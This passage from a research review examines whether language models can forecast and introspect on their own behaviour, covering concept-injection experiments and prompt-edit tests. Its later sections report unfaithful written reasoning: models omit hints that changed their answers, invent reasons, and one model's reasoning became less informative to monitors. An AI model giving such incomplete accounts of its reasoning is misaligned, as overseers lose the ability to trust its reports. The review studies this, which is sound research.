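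Training on one type of question often helped with others, but by different amounts. Training on long conversations, in which the model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct, raised Llama's and GPT-OSS's scores on the main benchmark but lowered Qwen's. Training also did not reliably give a model an advantage in predicting itself. Qwen could predict how Llama would respond to edits better than Llama could, although when Qwen and GPT-OSS were compared, each had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

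### Training moves the target

A model's forecasts and its other behaviour depend on the same network, so training it to forecast its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with users 60 per cent of the time, and a developer trains it to report this. If the training raises that rate to 70 per cent, the report is correct only for the model before training. The developer could go back to the original model and train it to report 70 per cent instead, but this may produce yet another rate. Repeating the process leads to a correct report only if it reaches a fixed point, which is a figure that is still correct after the model is trained to report it.

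Blandfort and Pawar measured this effect in four models. They trained each model to predict its tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. They estimated this tendency by comparing how often the model claimed a behaviour when doing so required a "yes" and when it required a "no". The table gives correlations on kinds of question they excluded from training. The last column shows how much the tendency itself changed (0.1 is 10 percentage points).

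| Model | Forecasts before training, and behaviour then | Forecasts after training, and new behaviour | Forecasts after training, and old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Qwen is the clearest example of a model whose forecasts lagged behind a change in its behaviour. After training, its forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar use Llama as their example because its behaviour changed most, but Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour better than its old, so they may have changed along with the behaviour.

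The size of the shift also depends on the training. Zeng and colleagues took most of their correct answers from each model before they trained it. Updating these answers during training made no significant difference to the results. Binder and colleagues had also noticed a small shift, and they trained their second model on how the first behaved after fine-tuning.

Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. After Llama learned to predict its tendency to say "yes", the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the test of demographic bias rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, although that average includes no information from Llama. Only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

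Blandfort and Pawar also trained Llama in Binder's style, which raised its accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. Its ability to describe its tendencies hardly changed, with the correlation for self-reports going from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern. Training can therefore make a model better at predicting its response to a given prompt without making it better at describing how it usually behaves.

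Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its network already computes much of what it needs to respond, so training only has to connect this to the forecast. On this account, a rate across many situations is not present in any single pass through the network, so training can only teach the model to associate certain kinds of question with certain numbers. They propose testing this by giving a model the same questions in two ways. In one, the model makes a separate forecast for each question and the experimenter averages them. In the other, it sees all the questions together and estimates the overall rate itself. If combining many cases is the difficulty, the model should do better with the first method.

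## Do language models report what goes on inside them?

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, recommended treatments for infections by applying written rules. If a doctor asked why it needed a certain fact, it displayed the rule it was applying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how language models work, treats asking a model to explain itself as a continuation of efforts like MYCIN's. But a language model has no list of rules to look up. It produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, so the explanation may have little to do with the process it describes.

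Reporting a process is different from predicting its output. Suppose a model predicts that it will answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59, and says it will carry the one. It can be right about the answer even if the network finds the sum in some other way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic calls predicting one's own output self-modelling, and reserves "introspection" for access to one's internal states. He also requires a report to depend on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a language model may only be repeating what it learned in training, and would then give the same answer whatever was happening inside it.

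### Concept injection

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often don't know what these numbers represent, which makes it hard to check a model's report about them. Concept injection avoids this problem by adding a known pattern to the activations. Lindsey's procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a word, such as "dust". Record the activations in one layer when the model reads "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents dust.
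2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and will do so on some trials but not others.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the pattern while the model reads this question and writes its answer.
4. Count the trial as a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought and identifies the concept, and does so before using the word itself.

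Without the last condition, the injection might make the model write "dust", and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the patterns at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. The model often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it ramble about the concept or write nonsense. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

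To test whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. Random patterns were also harder to detect, and even at a greater strength they led the model to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The explanation in step 2 seems to matter, because when Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

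Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies, in which people defended choices they had not made. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations on the text before the answer, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the pattern after the answer did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something, even though the reason it gives is false.

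Lindsey stresses that models usually fail in these experiments. He used only a few prompts, and models never encounter injections in ordinary use. The injected patterns may also have meanings for a model beyond the word they came from. Opus 4.1 sometimes described an injected thought as "overly intense", and the experiment does not show whether such details are accurate. Lindsey also did not show that the model forms a representation of its own state, and he thinks a set of narrow mechanisms could explain all the results.

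### What does the model detect?

Every injection puts the network in an unusual state, so a model could pass the test by detecting only that something is unusual. To check for this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had matched Claude's pattern of results in distinguishing injections from ordinary trials, but they often labelled the new trials as injections too. Neither model could reliably tell injections from manipulation through the prompt, even when "manipulation through the text" was a separate answer. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those might do better.

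Someone who has drunk too much coffee may notice her racing heart and wrongly blame nerves. Likewise, a model that mistakes a strange prompt for an injection may still have information about its internal state. Singh and colleagues accept this, but their deeper objection is that such a model may not represent its state at all. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too high could be just as accurate. They contrast this with reflective programs, such as those in 3-Lisp, which obtain a description of the values they are using and can act on it.

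Concept injection therefore does not show that a model observes its own activity from a separate, higher level, as one version of the hierarchical view would suggest. It also doesn't count against Ryle, because his claim was about what a comment can cover, not the mechanism that produces it.

Models also detect an injection more easily than they identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes this as evidence for two separate mechanisms, and notes that models often make up the concept. Success also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent when the prompt included a document about introspection, but this kind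 of information helped a Qwen model.

Training can improve models' ability both to detect injections and to identify the injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which, after a small amount of fine-tuning, models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections and identified 71.2 per cent of concepts not in the training examples, with no false alarms. It takes this as a sign that ordinary prompts fail to bring out abilities models already have. But Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may instead give a model a new mechanism for this one task.

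A model can do well on some tests of introspection without access to its activations. In one, experimenters sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the words, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. A correct report does not show special access if an observer could have given it too. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same problem about people's explanations.

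### Testing an explanation by changing the prompt

An experimenter can also test a model's explanations without examining its activations. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Adam Karvonen and three colleagues asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The model wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code alone, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The original names, which suggest an upper and a lower limit, were evidently a major cause of the error.

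Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. One model searches another's conversations for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. The researchers used the results to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially, even on conversations from a source they had not trained on. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw just the conversation text and had no training on their behaviour.

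Opus is more capable than either Qwen model, so this comparison could miss some privileged access. In the fairer test described earlier, neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted itself better than the other model did. After training on 23,944 examples, both could predict the effects of edits, apparently without using any information that an outsider lacked.

Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools that describe a model's activations in words, but none of them improved its predictions either. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other only 0.6 per cent of the time. Better tools might find the connection, but this result suggests that a model could have access to its activations and still fail to identify the cause of its behaviour.

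### Conflicting evidence on privileged access

Li, Guo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with the same two models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain Qwen3-8B's answers. In one task, Qwen received a multiple-choice question ending with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether and how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. In another, they replaced some of Qwen's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict the effect. The table shows how often each explainer's prediction was exactly right.

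| Change to predict | Qwen, after training | Llama, after training | Qwen, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe what different patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. A model can therefore have an advantage even when the activations aren't its own. As in the earlier comparisons, much of the advantage seems to come from similarity to the model being explained.

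Karvonen and colleagues do not know why their result differs from Li's. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models need more training before it helps with a wide range of questions. The tasks also differ in whether a model can make its prediction by briefly simulating itself. To predict the answer it would give without a hint, Qwen can work out its answer to the original question, which is a single letter. Llama can do the same, but it may get a different letter. Karvonen's questions often concern how frequently some feature appears in long responses, which a model cannot work out this way. This difference would explain both results, though nobody has tested that explanation on these two sets of questions.

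Other evidence is also mixed. The advantage that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found for models' explanations of their own answers may come partly from their access to their own written reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, cites a finding that models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

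When an outsider explains a model's behaviour as well as the model does, the result supports Ryle's claim that people comment on themselves in much the same way as they comment on others. Li's result with hints suggests that the claim does not hold for every question about a language model. Neither result shows whether an explanation can cover itself, because in both experiments the explanation was about a separate piece of behaviour.

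### Written reasoning as work and account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To multiply 37 by 48, a model might write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, that 37 × 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1,776. Because the model reads each line before it writes the next, a mistake in the first line can make the answer wrong. The text is therefore part of the calculation. People also read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, but it can leave out something important even when it helps the model calculate.

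Li and colleagues based their hint task on experiments that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Chen's group gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Despite these omissions, the written steps may still have helped the models reach their answers.

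In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues still found unfaithful reasoning when they ran their automated investigations on reasoning models, even in ordinary conversations without planted hints. They also asked Qwen models, with reasoning mode turned off, to explain answers to exam questions that contained a cue. They then trained the models on explanations from their investigations and asked again.

| Model | Credits the cue when it changed the answer | Credits the cue when it made little or no difference |
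|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 70% | 29% |

The smaller model learned to mention cues more often, but not to recognise when they mattered. A test that counted only correct mentions would have made it look much more honest. The larger model became somewhat better at recognising when cues mattered, but it also named them as an influence more often when they had made little difference.

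Training a model's written reasoning directly can also give misleadingly good results. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on a more general set. Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need that reasoning to be informative in ordinary cases too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less informative to monitors.

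Written reasoning fits the complementary view well in one respect. Like a recipe, the text guides the next step only once the network reads it. The models' failure to mention the hints does not support Löfgren's stronger claim that a language cannot fully describe its own interpretation, because they could have written "The hint changed my answer" in ordinary English.
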